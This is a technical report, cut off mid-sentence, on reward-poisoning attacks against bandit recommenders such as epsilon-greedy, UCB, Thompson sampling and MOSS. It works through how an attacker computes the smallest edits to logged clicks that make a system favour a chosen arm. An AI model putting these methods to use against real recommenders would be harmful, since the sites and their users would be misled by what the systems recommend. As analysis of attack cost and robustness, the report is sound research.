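# Why empirical-mean bandit algorithms are vulnerable to reward poisoning, and which variants share the weakness

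## Bandit learning and reward poisoning

A multi-armed bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and sees a payoff only for the option it chose. It is designed to maximize its total payoff. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. The problem first arose in medical trials, whose designers wanted to learn which treatment works while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), the prominent users are now on the Web, where these algorithms pick headlines, advertisements and search results.

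Many bandit algorithms judge an option by the average of its recorded payoffs, so an attacker can steer them towards a chosen option by changing some of those payoffs or adding false ones. This is called reward poisoning. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that it works against two popular algorithms with only small total changes to the payoffs. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) argued more generally that algorithms that rely on averages are vulnerable, because an attacker can find the smallest change needed to a stored log by solving a quadratic program with linear constraints, which standard software can do.

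Linearity explains only part of the vulnerability. A good learner rarely samples options it rates as inferior, so an attacker may need to alter only a few records. Attackers also differ in whether they can see the learner's latest choice. Separating these causes requires the standard model of the learner and a fairly careful account of the attacker.

### The stochastic bandit

The learner has K options, called arms, and a horizon of T rounds. In each round it chooses, or pulls, one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. It learns nothing about the arms it did not pull. Arm a has a mean reward μₐ, which the learner does not know. Analyses usually assume that the noise around this mean is σ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large deviations are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

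Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, use a news site as their example, and Liu and Shroff adopted it. The site has K articles and shows one to each visitor. A click is a reward of 1, no click a reward of 0. The site logs clicks all day and updates its recommender at night. (Ma and colleagues also give the site some information about each visitor, such as age and location, which makes theirs a contextual bandit. The plain version leaves that out.)

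Say there are two articles: A, which 10% of visitors would click, and B, which 5% would. The gap Δ between B and the best arm is 0.05, so every showing of B loses the site 0.05 clicks on average. Regret is this loss added up over all rounds:

R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)]

where Nₐ(T) is the number of pulls of arm a in T rounds and E is the expected value. A site that showed the two articles equally often for ever would have a regret of 0.025·T. A learner worth using has regret that grows more slowly than T.

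The empirical mean of an arm a is the sum of its recorded rewards divided by Nₐ, its number of pulls. If B has had 100 showings and 5 clicks, its empirical mean is 0.05. An attacker who changes one recorded reward by c moves the empirical mean by exactly c/Nₐ, whatever the other records are. Changing one of B's rewards from 0 to 1 therefore raises its mean by one percentage point, to 0.06. The same change would raise the mean of an article with 900 showings by about a ninth of a point.

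### Four choice rules

**Epsilon-greedy.** In round t, the learner picks an arm uniformly at random with a small probability εₜ, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest empirical mean. If ε is constant, the learner keeps wasting a fixed share of its rounds and regret grows linearly, as the survey *Online Learning* (2018) points out. A schedule that falls like 1/t can reduce regret to order log T if the designer knows a lower bound on the gap.

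**UCB.** The upper confidence bound algorithm ranks the arms by an index and pulls the highest:

index of arm a in round t = empirical mean of a + 3σ·√(log t / Nₐ)

The added term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the arm collects pulls. In round 10,000, the bonus is 0.91σ for an arm with 100 pulls and 0.09σ for an arm with 9,900 pulls (own calculation), so the rule can choose the less-used arm even if its average reward is somewhat lower. The factor 3σ comes from the version that Jun and colleagues and Liu and Shroff both attack. The rule is deterministic, so the same records always lead to the same pull, except when arms tie.

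**Explore-then-commit.** The learner pulls the arms in turn for a while, then chooses the one with the highest empirical mean and pulls it in every remaining round. This is an ordinary A/B test. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) describes a company that shows two website layouts equally often, then keeps the apparent winner for the rest of the month. The length of the test may be fixed in advance or depend on how clear the data are.

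**Thompson sampling.** For each arm, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the arm's true mean. It draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For normally distributed rewards with known σ and an uninformative prior, arm a's distribution is normal, centred on the empirical mean, with variance σ²/Nₐ. (Liu and Shroff give the centre as the empirical mean divided by σ², which looks like a slip; the two agree only when σ is 1.) An arm with few pulls has a wide distribution and so occasionally produces a high draw, which serves the same purpose as UCB's bonus.

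These rules need little more than each arm's empirical mean and number of pulls. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) defines a mean-based algorithm as one whose choice depends only on these two quantities and meets two monotonicity conditions: a higher empirical mean never makes an arm less likely to be chosen, and more pulls never make an arm that trails in empirical mean more likely to be chosen. The paper places UCB, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling in this class.

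### Why inferior arms get few pulls

Take UCB, and suppose that every empirical mean lies within one bonus of the true mean, which is what the size of the bonus should ensure most of the time. Then the best arm's index is at least its true mean μ*. The index of an inferior arm a is at most μₐ plus twice its bonus. So UCB can pull a only while twice the bonus is at least as large as the gap Δₐ, and solving for the number of pulls gives

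Nₐ ≤ 36σ² · log t / Δₐ²

Once arm a has that many pulls, the algorithm pulls it again only after log t has grown enough, which takes longer each time. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives this argument, but the constant 36 is this report's own calculation for the 3σ bonus.

Any algorithm whose regret is at most C·log T, not only UCB, pulls an inferior arm a at most (C/Δₐ)·log T times in expectation. Jun and colleagues give a short proof. No term in the regret sum is negative, so the single term Δₐ·E[Nₐ(T)] cannot exceed C·log T either, and dividing by Δₐ gives the bound. In their two-armed simulation with no attacker, UCB pulled the inferior arm 156 times in 10 million rounds. Their epsilon-greedy learner, with εₜ = 1/t, pulled it 6 times in 10,000 rounds, about what the random draws alone would produce (half the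 sum of 1/t up to 10,000 is 4.9, own calculation).

A learner cannot do much better than this. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove a version of Lai and Robbins's 1985 theorem for click-like rewards. It covers any algorithm whose pulls of inferior arms grow more slowly than any positive power of T on every such problem. When T is large, such an algorithm must pull inferior arm a at least about log T / kl(μₐ, μ*) times, where kl is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily the two click rates can be told apart from data. The constant multiplying log T can be large when the click rates are close. With a million visitors, the formula gives about 830 showings of the worse article for rates of 5% and 10%, and about 12,300 for rates of 4% and 5%. Both figures are this report's own calculations, and the theorem is exact only in the limit of large T.

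Some common algorithms do not achieve regret of order log T. Garivier and colleagues show that explore-then-commit cannot do so if the test length is fixed in advance without knowledge of the gap. It can if the length depends on the data, but its regret is then about twice that of UCB in the long run. Epsilon-greedy with the best constant ε, around T^(−1/3), has regret of order T^(2/3), as *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) notes in its background material. This ε gives about 10,000 random pulls in a million rounds (own calculation). An attacker who must alter a reward each time the learner tries the wrong arm would much rather face a learner that tries it a few hundred times.

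### What the attacker can see and when

An attacker could also falsify the visitor data or swap the article that the site displays. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), in its review of earlier work, lists these as context poisoning and action poisoning, separately from attacks on rewards. The important differences among reward attackers are when they act and what they can see at that moment.

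An offline attacker edits a stored log. On the news site, this is someone who gets into the back end at night, after the day's clicks are in and before the recommender updates. Ma and colleagues assume that this attacker has the whole history and knows the algorithm, and so can plan all the changes together before making any of them.

An online attacker works round by round while the learner runs. An observing attacker is an online attacker who sees which arm the learner pulls and what reward it produces before deciding what reward to pass on. Jun and colleagues have in mind large systems in which one module chooses the article and another matches clicks to articles. Whoever controls the matching step is an observing attacker.

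A non-observing attacker must choose its changes to the rewards before the learner draws an arm. In the protocol of Xu and colleagues, the learner chooses a probability for each arm, the environment generates a reward for every arm, and the attacker can replace any of those rewards. The learner then draws an arm and receives its reward, including any change the attacker made. A rough analogy is bots that arrive at the news site already planning to click on B if they are shown it and on nothing else.

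For UCB, the two online positions are nearly equivalent, since anyone who knows the rule and the records can compute the next pull. Xu and colleagues make this point about deterministic algorithms generally. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling draw at random, so seeing the pull gives an attacker a large advantage. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simple attack that pushes the best arm's reward below the runner-up's mean whenever the learner pulls the best arm. An attacker who observes the pull may need total corruption of only order log T, or at least less than order T, depending on the algorithm. An attacker who doesn't must lower the best arm's reward in all T rounds.

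The vocabulary in this literature is confusingly inconsistent. Wang and colleagues use "attack" for changes by an observing attacker and "corruption" for changes by a non-observing one, and they reserve "weak" for an adversary that ignores the learner's behaviour. Xu and colleagues use "weak" for the non-observing attacker. Ma and colleagues use "strong attack" for an offline attack that wins by a set margin, regardless of what the attacker can see.

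### What an attack costs

Suppose the news site has logged 900 showings of A with 90 clicks and 100 showings of B with 5 clicks, and that it will show whichever article has the higher empirical mean. B is the target arm, the one the attacker wants pulled. An offline attacker can turn six of B's non-clicks into clicks, which lifts its mean to 11%, above A's 10%. Raising the target's recorded rewards in this way is promotion. The alternative is suppression, which lowers the recorded rewards of the other arms, and in this log it would take the erasure of 46 of A's clicks to bring A below 5%. (All the figures in this example are own calculations.)

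Count cost is the number of corrupted rounds or false records, which is 6 for the promotion. Magnitude cost measures the size of the changes. Its l1 form is the sum of the absolute changes, also 6 here, and its l2 form is the square root of the summed squares, about 2.45. If the attacker instead adds 0.06 to each of B's 100 records, the mean is still 11% and the l1 cost is still 6, but the count cost is 100 and the l2 cost is only 0.6. An attacker who minimises l2 cost will therefore spread small changes over every record of an arm, while one who minimises count cost will make a few large changes.

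A click log cannot record 0.06 of a click, but Ma and colleagues, Jun and colleagues, and Liu and Shroff all let the attacker add any real number to a reward. Jun and colleagues say that bounded or discrete rewards would need a new analysis. Xu and colleagues keep every corrupted reward between 0 and 1. This bound also affects the cost measures. If all rewards stay between 0 and 1, no single change exceeds 1, so the l1 cost of the altered records cannot exceed their number. Without the bound, a single change can be arbitrarily large and still have a count cost of 1.

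Measuring corruption by a non-observing attacker requires a further convention, because the attacker may alter rewards that the learner never receives. Xu and colleagues count a round as corrupted if the attacker changed the reward of any arm in it, pulled or not. Wang and colleagues define the magnitude version, which adds up the largest change to any arm in each round. Comparing a budget under either convention with the l1 cost of an observing attacker requires care.

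### Winning the next pull and winning nearly all of them

Liu and Shroff say both their offline and online attacks aim to make the learner regard the target arm as the best, but they formalize this goal differently for each. Offline, the attacker wants the learner to pull the target in round T+1 with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerance δ is needed because epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling choose arms partly at random, and editing the log cannot remove that randomness. Online, the attacker wants the learner to pull the target in T − o(T) of the T rounds, so the other arms' share of pulls shrinks to zero as T grows.

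When the recommender updates once a night, an attack that wins the next pull can last until the following update, as Ma and colleagues note. But the log keeps growing. In the example, six false clicks put B in the lead, and the site shows it to, say, 1,000 visitors the next day. About 50 of them click. B's record is now 61 clicks in 1,100 showings, or 5.5%, and A regains the lead at the next update (own calculation). The attacker would have to return every night or make a much larger change at the start. A proof that some log can be edited so that the target wins round T+1 therefore does not show that an attack can secure T − o(T) pulls, because that attack must keep working as honest rewards are added.

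Some papers also use similar wording for weaker goals. In setting up their online model, Liu and Shroff at one point require only that the number of target pulls be proportional to T, which pulling the target in a steady 1% of rounds would satisfy. Xu and colleagues call an algorithm "vulnerable" if corrupting o(T) rounds can give it linear regret on some problem, a definition that doesn't involve a target arm. Their stricter term, "completely vulnerable", requires the target to be pulled in all but o(T) rounds.

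| Attacker | When the attacker fixes the change | Cost measure | Permitted changes | Goal | Studied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | After the log is complete, before the update | Magnitude, l2 or its square | Any real number | Target arm at the next pull, or until the next update | Ma and colleagues; Liu and Shroff |
| Online, observing | After seeing the pull and its reward | Magnitude, l1 | Any real number | Target arm in T − o(T) rounds | Jun and colleagues; Liu and Shroff |
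| Online, non-observing | Before the learner draws its arm | Count, whether or not the learner pulls the altered arm | Rewards stay between 0 and 1 | Target arm in T − o(T) rounds | Xu and colleagues |

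## Offline poisoning as an optimisation problem

An offline attacker who edits recorded rewards cannot change how often the learner pulled each arm. Because those counts are fixed, finding the smallest change to the rewards that achieves the attacker's goal is a standard optimisation problem. In 2018, Ma and colleagues treated attacks on contextual bandits as convex optimisation. A year later, Liu and Shroff did the same for epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling.

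### The program

Let cₜ be the amount the attacker adds to the reward recorded in round t. It can be negative or zero. Liu and Shroff look for the changes that

minimise c₁² + c₂² + … + c_T²

subject to the learner pulling the target arm in round T+1 with probability at least 1 − δ.

The objective is the square of the l2 cost. Squaring makes the algebra easier and doesn't change which attack minimises the cost. The constraint is different for each learning algorithm, so the attacker has to know which one is running.

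Write mₐ for the number of pulls of arm a in the log and x̄ₐ for its empirical mean before the attack. Let sₐ be the shift in that mean, which is the sum of the changes to arm a's rewards divided by mₐ. A star marks the target arm. When epsilon-greedy is not exploring, it pulls the arm with the highest empirical mean, so the attacker needs

x̄* + s* ≥ x̄ₐ + sₐ + ξ for every other arm a

where ξ is a small positive margin that rules out ties. The learner then pulls the target unless it explores and happens to draw another arm, and Liu and Shroff set δ equal to the probability of that. With five arms and εₜ = 1/t, it happens less than once in a thousand attempts after 1,000 rounds (own calculation). The attacker doesn't need to know the exploration schedule to solve the problem.

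For UCB the comparison includes the exploration bonuses:

x̄* + s* + b* ≥ x̄ₐ + sₐ + bₐ + ξ, where bₐ = 3σ·√(log(T+1)/mₐ)

The square root and the logarithm contain only σ, T and mₐ, which are all known before the attack starts, so the bonuses are constants. The unknowns enter only through the shifts, and each shift is a sum of changes divided by a known count. Both learners therefore give K − 1 linear inequalities in T unknowns, and minimising a sum of squares under linear inequalities is a quadratic program.

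This depends on what the attacker is allowed to edit. An attacker who adds false records without altering the genuine ones also changes mₐ, and the index is not linear in mₐ. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker of that kind. An attacker who alters rewards while the learner is running also changes which arms the learner pulls afterwards, so the counts are not known in advance.

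### Why a cheapest attack exists

A working attack is easy to find. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged and, for each other arm, adds the same amount to every reward, chosen so that the arm's mean ends up exactly ξ below the target's. For UCB, the comparison includes the bonuses. Liu and Shroff use essentially this construction.

The attack is guaranteed to be feasible only if the learner has pulled every arm at least once and rewards can take any real value. An arm without pulls has no mean, and UCB tries it first whatever the log contains. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, attacking UCB can be impossible. For example, with σ = 0.5 and T = 1,000, a rival arm with 4 pulls has a bonus of about 1.97, while a target arm with 900 pulls has an index of at most about 1.13 (own calculation).

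The existence of a successful attack does not prove that a smallest one exists. In their proof, Liu and Shroff describe the constraint set as compact (here, closed and bounded), which would guarantee a smallest attack. This description is loose, because the set is unbounded. Adding the same number to every reward in the log leaves all differences between arms unchanged, so a successful attack still succeeds after such a shift, however large the number.

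The conclusion is still right, because the cost grows as the changes grow. Take any successful attack and call its l2 cost C. Any attack with a lower cost must lie within distance C of making no change. The successful attacks within that distance form a closed and bounded set, so the cost reaches its minimum there. The conclusion also follows from a theorem that Marguerite Frank and Paul Wolfe proved in 1956, which *Non-polyhedral extensions of the Frank-and-Wolfe theorem* (2018) generalises. The theorem states that a quadratic function that is bounded below on a polyhedron attains its minimum there. It applies here because a sum of squares is never negative and linear inequalities define a polyhedron.

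Liu and Shroff claim at least one optimal attack. In fact there is exactly one for epsilon-greedy and UCB. If two different attacks tied for cheapest, their average would also satisfy the linear constraints, and its sum of squares would be lower. (None of this helps when no attack works at all, which can happen in linear models.)

### One shift per arm

The program has T unknowns, but the attacker can get rid of most of them. Suppose the attacker has decided to move some arm's mean by s. The changes to that arm's m rewards must then add up to m·s. Among all ways of reaching this total, equal changes have the smallest sum of squares, so every reward of the arm moves by s and the squared cost is m·s². This leaves one unknown per arm:

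minimise Σₐ mₐ·sₐ²

under the same inequalities as before. Moving the mean of an arm with m pulls by s thus has an l2 cost of s·√m. The same shift is ten times as expensive for an arm with 1,600 pulls as for one with 16.

Now take two arms, the target with m* pulls and a rival with m. Let D be the gap to close: the rival's score minus the target's, plus the margin, where "score" means the empirical mean for epsilon-greedy and the index for UCB. The attacker raises the target by s* and lowers the rival by s, with s* + s = D. Setting the derivative of m*·s*² + m·s² to zero gives m*·s* = m·s, and so

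s* = D·m/(m + m*)

s = D·m*/(m + m*)

l2 cost = D·√(m·m*/(m + m*))

The attack shifts the mean of the less-pulled arm further. The fraction under the root is at least half the smaller pull count and always below it, so the L2 norm of the reward changes lies between 0.71 and 1 times D·√(the smaller count). Once one arm has most of the pulls, pulling it more barely changes this norm.

With more than two arms, the K unknowns reduce to a single level L (own derivation). The attacker lowers every rival whose score is above L to L, leaves the other rivals alone, and brings the target to L + ξ. The best L is the average score of the arms that move, weighted by their pulls, with the target counted at ξ below its recorded score. The attacker can compute this L from a sorted list of K scores, however long the log is.

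### A worked example

In an example log with T = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, the rival has an empirical mean of 0.6 from 984 pulls, and the target has a mean of 0.4 from 16 pulls. The margin is small enough to ignore. All figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

Against epsilon-greedy, D is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The fraction m·m*/(m + m*) is 984 × 16/1,000 = 15.7, and its square root is 3.97, so the l2 norm of the attacker's changes is about 0.2 × 3.97 = 0.79. The l2 norm of the whole log, the square root of the sum of all squared rewards, is about 19.2, so the changes come to 4% of it.

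The attacker adds 0.197 to each of the target's 16 rewards and subtracts 0.003 from each of the rival's 984. Both means become 0.597, the average of all 1,000 rewards in the original log. The attack closes the gap between the means almost entirely by raising the target's mean. But the total added to the target's rewards equals the total subtracted from the rival's, 3.15, because of the condition m*·s* = m·s.

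This makes the solution inefficient under other cost measures. Its l1 cost is 6.3, although the attacker could succeed at an l1 cost of 3.2 by adding 0.2 to each of the target's 16 rewards and changing nothing else. Its count cost is 1,000 because it changes every reward in the log, while changing only the target's rewards would have a count cost of 16.

Now suppose the learner is UCB, with the same log. The target's bonus is 0.197 because it has only 16 pulls, and the rival's is 0.025. The indices are 0.597 for the target and 0.625 for the rival, so D is 0.028. The counts are the same, so the factor is still 3.97, and the required perturbation is about 0.11, or 0.6% of the norm. It is this small because UCB's bonuses close 86% of the gap between the means, and the attacker has to close only the rest.

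### Why UCB's indices stay close together

UCB's bonus nearly makes up for the target's lower mean because of how the algorithm chooses arms. Each pull of an arm shrinks its bonus, while the bonuses of the other arms grow slowly with log t. The learner switches as soon as another arm's index is higher, so no index can stay far ahead for long.

Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, make this exact for an idealised UCB that has no noise and can pull arms in fractional amounts. In that version all arms have the same index at every moment. For the two arms here, equal indices mean

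0.6 + 3σ·√(log T/m) = 0.4 + 3σ·√(log T/m*), with m + m* = 1,000

which gives about 12 pulls for the target (own calculation). Han and colleagues then prove that the pull counts of the real, noisy algorithm approach these idealised counts in ratio as T grows. Their version of UCB uses log T in every round, while Liu and Shroff's uses log t, but the two formulas agree at the end of the log.

A step in the proof in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) illustrates how close the indices are. When UCB last pulled either the best arm or the inferior arm, that arm's index was at least as high as the other's. Khamaru and Zhang use these two comparisons to bound the pull counts above and below, and the bounds converge.

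The comparison at the target's last pull also gives a rough estimate of the gap the attacker must close. Going from 15 pulls to 16 lowers the target's bonus by 0.0065, and the new reward moves its mean by around σ/16, or 0.006, in either direction. Just after that pull, the target should therefore typically trail by about 0.01, and its growing bonus then tends to narrow the gap (own calculation). The worked example, with 16 pulls and a gap of 0.028, thus probably requires a larger perturbation than is typical for a log that UCB itself produced. With a gap of 0.01, the attacker would need a perturbation of about 0.04, or 0.2% of the norm.

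The balance seems to hold for more than one bonus formula. *Allocation Stability and Wald Inference under Variance-Aware UCB* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-armed UCB whose bonus depends on each arm's estimated variance. It defines "balancing counts" at which the two indices, computed with the true means and variances, are equal. The inferior arm's count always settles near its balancing count. The best arm's count can remain random, but only in a narrow range of gaps and variances.

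The balance requires a learner that keeps its records up to date, but in the offline attack, Liu and Shroff's learner, like the news site, takes in the stored rewards only at the end of a batch. A UCB learner with frozen records would pull the same arm for nearly the whole batch, since only log t would still be changing, and the indices could be far apart by the end. The result that small changes to the rewards are enough to attack UCB therefore applies to a learner that updates every round and whose log an attacker can edit at some point. That might describe a site that retrains from its stored history, but it does not quite describe the news site, which learns only at night.

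### The 1,000 trials

Liu and Shroff tested their attacks on simulated bandits with five arms and normally distributed noise with σ = 0.1. In each of 1,000 trials, they fixed the target arm's mean at 0 and drew the other four means uniformly between 0 and 1. They ran the learner for 1,000 rounds without interference, then solved the optimisation problem with ξ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05. They measured cost by the poisoning effort ratio from Ma and colleagues, which is the l2 cost divided by the norm of the original rewards. This is the percentage used in the worked example.

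The effort stayed under 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling, whose constraint is convex but not linear. Every attack succeeded, but the success rate is not very informative because Liu and Shroff counted a trial as a success if the poisoned log met the constraint on the next pull. Their theorems already guarantee this for epsilon-greedy and UCB, so a failure there would have meant a bug in the solver. They did not let the learner continue on the poisoned log.

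The attack sizes are more informative, and the formulas above roughly account for them (own calculations in this paragraph and the next). For epsilon-greedy, raising the target alone to the level of the leading arm takes a change of norm D·√m*. Since the target's true mean is 0, D is close to the leader's mean. The norm of the log is close to the leader's mean times √1,000, because the leader has nearly all the pulls. The leader's mean cancels, so the effort, which is the ratio of these two norms, is about √(m*/1,000) whatever the gap was. An effort of 10% would mean the target had been pulled ten times. With εₜ = 1/t and five arms, random exploration gives each arm only about 1.5 pulls in 1,000 rounds, so an effort of around 5% would be typical.

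For UCB, the highest of the four random means is 0.8 on average. With noise this small, the target's bonus late in the log is 0.79 after one pull, close to the leader's index of about 0.83, and 0.56 after two. With two pulls, the gap can be as large as about 0.23 apart from noise, and the effort about 1.4%, which is consistent with a histogram that ends below 2%.

The experiment tests a favourable case for the attacker. The target is the worst arm by a wide margin and the noise is low, so the learner has hardly sampled the arm that the attacker needs to promote. Measuring the attack effort at higher noise levels, or with a target close to the best arm, would have been useful because these change the sample counts and the gap in opposite directions.

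The poisoning effort ratio also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to every reward in the worked example leaves the learner's choices and the attacker's task unchanged, but it raises the norm of the log from 19 to 335 and lowers the effort against epsilon-greedy from 4% to 0.24% (own calculation). Percentages from problems with different reward scales are therefore hard to compare.

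### Does linearity explain the weakness?

Liu and Shroff trace the vulnerability of empirical-mean algorithms to these linear constraints and extend the argument to many other UCB variants and to explore-then-commit.

This explains why the attack is easy to compute. It doesn't explain why the attack is cheap. One way to separate the two is to hold the learning rule and the means fixed and vary only the counts (own calculations, with the margin left out):

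| Rule applied to the log | Pulls of rival and target | Gap D | l2 cost | Share of the log's norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epsilon-greedy | 984 and 16 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 4% |
| UCB | 984 and 16 | 0.028 | 0.11 | 0.6% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 500 and 500 | 0.2 | 3.16 | 19% |
| UCB | 500 and 500 | 0.2 | 3.16 | 19% |

All four constraints are linear, yet the minimum objective value varies by a factor of nearly 30. When both arms have 500 pulls, as after the test phase of explore-then-commit, the attacker has to shift a mean that rests on many observations, and the minimum is four times as high as for epsilon-greedy on the lopsided log. Equal counts also give equal UCB bonuses, so if an engineer loads UCB with an evenly sampled log, the attacker has to close the full gap. UCB's low minimum therefore comes from the uneven logs it tends to produce.

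The attack looks even smaller in longer logs. After a million rounds with the same two means, the idealised UCB would have pulled the target about 31 times. Closing the full gap of 0.2 would then require reward changes with a norm of 1.1, only 0.2% of the norm of all the logged rewards (own calculation). This is because the target's count hardly grows, while the rest of the log grows in proportion to T.

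Small changes to the rewards can also defeat nonlinear rules. Liu and Shroff's result for Thompson sampling is one example, and they remark that they had expected Bayesian algorithms to be more robust because the exact constraint is intractable. A simpler example is a learner that ranks arms by their median reward, which is not a linear function of the rewards. In the lopsided log above, the attacker only needs to raise the highest nine of the target's 16 rewards to 0.6. For a typical normal sample, this takes a change with an l2 norm of no more than about 0.45, compared with the 0.79 needed against the mean (own calculation). This comparison allows unbounded changes and does not show that medians are weak under every measure of attack size, since changing a single reward can move a mean, but not a median, by any amount.

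Finding a workable attack doesn't require linearity either. An attacker who knows a mean-based rule can simulate its next choice and raise the target's rewards step by step until the rule chooses the target. The quadratic program adds a guarantee that no other successful edit has a smaller l2 norm. This matters to an attacker who must keep the changes small, and perhaps more to a defender who wants to know the smallest manipulation that could have changed a decision.

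Because the constraints are linear, an attacker can compute the best attack. How much that attack must change the rewards depends on the gap between the arms' scores and on how many times the less-pulled arm was pulled.

### One pull and many pulls

The program makes the learner pull the target in round T+1. If the learner updates after every round, the attack may produce no further pulls. In the worked example, suppose the attacker edits the log with ξ = 0.001, and UCB pulls the target in round 1,001 and receives an unpoisoned reward of 0.4. The target's bonus shrinks and its mean drops slightly, so the rival's index is again higher, by about 0.007. If all later rewards equal the true means of 0.6 and 0.4, the learner does not return to the target until around round 1,300 (own calculation). The advantage is short-lived because UCB keeps the arms' indices close together, which is also why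 a small edit to the log is enough to change the next pull.

To keep the target ahead for a million rounds by editing the same log, the attacker must lower the rival's mean so far that its index never catches up, even as its bonus grows with log t. Raising the target's 16 logged rewards fails because the honest rewards that follow outweigh them. The attacker therefore has to subtract 0.234 from each of the rival's 984 rewards, which brings their mean down to about 0.366. This change has an l2 norm of about 7.4, which is 38% of the norm of the logged rewards and more than sixty times the change needed for a single pull (own calculation, again without noise in the later rewards).

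Zeng and colleagues prove a related result for an attacker who can only add false records, with permitted reward values, before deployment. To make UCB pull the target in every later round, the attacker needs on the order of K·log T records if the target's mean is well above the lowest permitted reward, and on the order of T^(2/3)·(K·log T)^(1/3) if it is at or very near that reward. They prove the lower bound by considering the final round, when UCB must still choose the target even though a number of genuine rewards proportional to T has diluted the false ones. They assume that the genuine log is short, so these orders do not apply directly to a site with a long history. In both cases, however, the required number of false records grows with the period that the attacker wants to control, and an optimisation problem that ends at round T+1 has no term for that period.

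## Which UCB variants and other rules share the weakness

Liu and Shroff derive the quadratic program for epsilon-greedy and UCB, then add in one sentence that the result also holds for many other UCB variants and for explore-then-commit. They don't name the UCB variants or give an argument for any of them. The claim is mostly right, but some rules need a different calculation. For a few, the attacker is sure to find an attack that works, but it may not be the one that changes the rewards least.

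How easily the attack extends to another rule depends on how the recorded rewards enter an arm's score. The pull counts in a stored log are fixed, so any term that depends only on the counts, the round number and the horizon is a constant. If the score is the empirical mean plus such a constant, the constraints are linear and the same quadratic program applies. If the score is some other increasing function of the mean, the constraints are nonlinear but still easy to handle. Rules that also use the spread of an arm's rewards are harder to handle.

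### Bonuses built only from counts

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1, whose bonus is √(2·log t/mₐ). This differs from the 3σ version only in its constant. Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, replaced the round number with the horizon. Their rule, MOSS, has the index

x̄ₐ + √(max(log(T/(K·mₐ)), 0)/mₐ)

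for rewards between 0 and 1. Its worst-case regret is of order √(KT), without the logarithmic factor in the bound for UCB1. The bonus falls to zero once an arm has had T/K pulls.

The MOSS bonus depends only on mₐ, K and T, so the attacker solves the same program as for UCB with a different constant in each inequality, and the solution is exact. With two arms, the smallest l2 norm of the reward changes is still D·√(m·m*/(m + m*)), where D is now the gap between the MOSS indices. The attacker must also know the horizon that the designer entered, because the log shows only the current round.

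After the edit, an arm's index under MOSS stays unchanged until the learner pulls that arm again, whereas under UCB it slowly rises because the bonus grows with log t. Suppose the horizon is 10,000, the true means are 0.6 for the rival and 0.4 for the target, and 1,000 rounds have passed. The two MOSS indices are equal when the rival has about 928 pulls and the target about 72, and the rival's bonus is then 0.043. If an attacker lowers the rival's recorded mean to just below 0.357, its index falls below the target's true mean, and apart from noise the learner never returns to it. This requires subtracting about 0.243 from each of the 928 rewards, a change with an l2 norm of 7.4 (own calculation). Winning only the next pull takes a much smaller change, but the target's lead is then usually as short-lived as it is under UCB.

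Han and colleagues' result that UCB's pull counts settle near predictable values does not extend to MOSS. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) proves that rules of the MOSS family are not stable, so there is no fixed sequence whose ratio to their pull counts approaches 1 as T grows. This doesn't affect the program, because an attacker can read the actual counts from the log. But while the arms' true means are roughly enough to predict how much an attacker must change the rewards under UCB, they are not enough under MOSS.

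Auer and colleagues also proposed UCB2, which works in epochs. The learner picks the arm with the highest index and pulls it τ(r+1) − τ(r) times in a row, where r is the number of epochs that arm has had and τ(r) is (1+α)^r rounded up. The bonus depends on r and the round number, so the constraints are again linear. But the attacker has to give the target the highest index at the start of an epoch, and the target may then be pulled more than once. With α = 0.5, a target that has had 18 pulls would get 8 more in its next epoch. With α = 0.001, the value Auer and colleagues used in their experiments, every epoch is at most one pull long until the arm has had about 1,000 pulls (own calculations).

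### Indices that curve with the mean

Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, define the index of an arm as

the largest q between 0 and 1 with mₐ·kl(x̄ₐ, q) ≤ log t + c·log log t

where kl is the divergence between two click rates from the Lai and Robbins bound. Their theorem uses c = 3, but they recommend c = 0 in practice. The index is the highest click rate that the data do not yet rule out. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) points out that ordinary UCB is the same rule with a quadratic divergence in place of kl. If the divergence is 2(x̄ₐ − q)², the equation has the solution x̄ₐ plus a constant, which is why UCB gives linear constraints. With kl there is no closed form, and the size of the bonus depends on the mean.

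The index still rises with the mean. Suppose the attacker raises an arm's mean from p to p′. For any q above p′, the divergence kl(p′, q) is smaller than kl(p, q) because the mean has moved towards q, so any such q that was allowed before is still allowed. Since the index is also never below the mean, it cannot fall.

This is all the attacker needs. Fix the target's final mean at some value x. That determines the target's index, and each rival's index must stay below it by the margin ξ. Because a rival's index rises with its mean, the condition is the same as an upper limit Lₐ(x) on that mean. Rivals already below their limits need no change, and the others should come down exactly to the limit. The squared l2 cost is then

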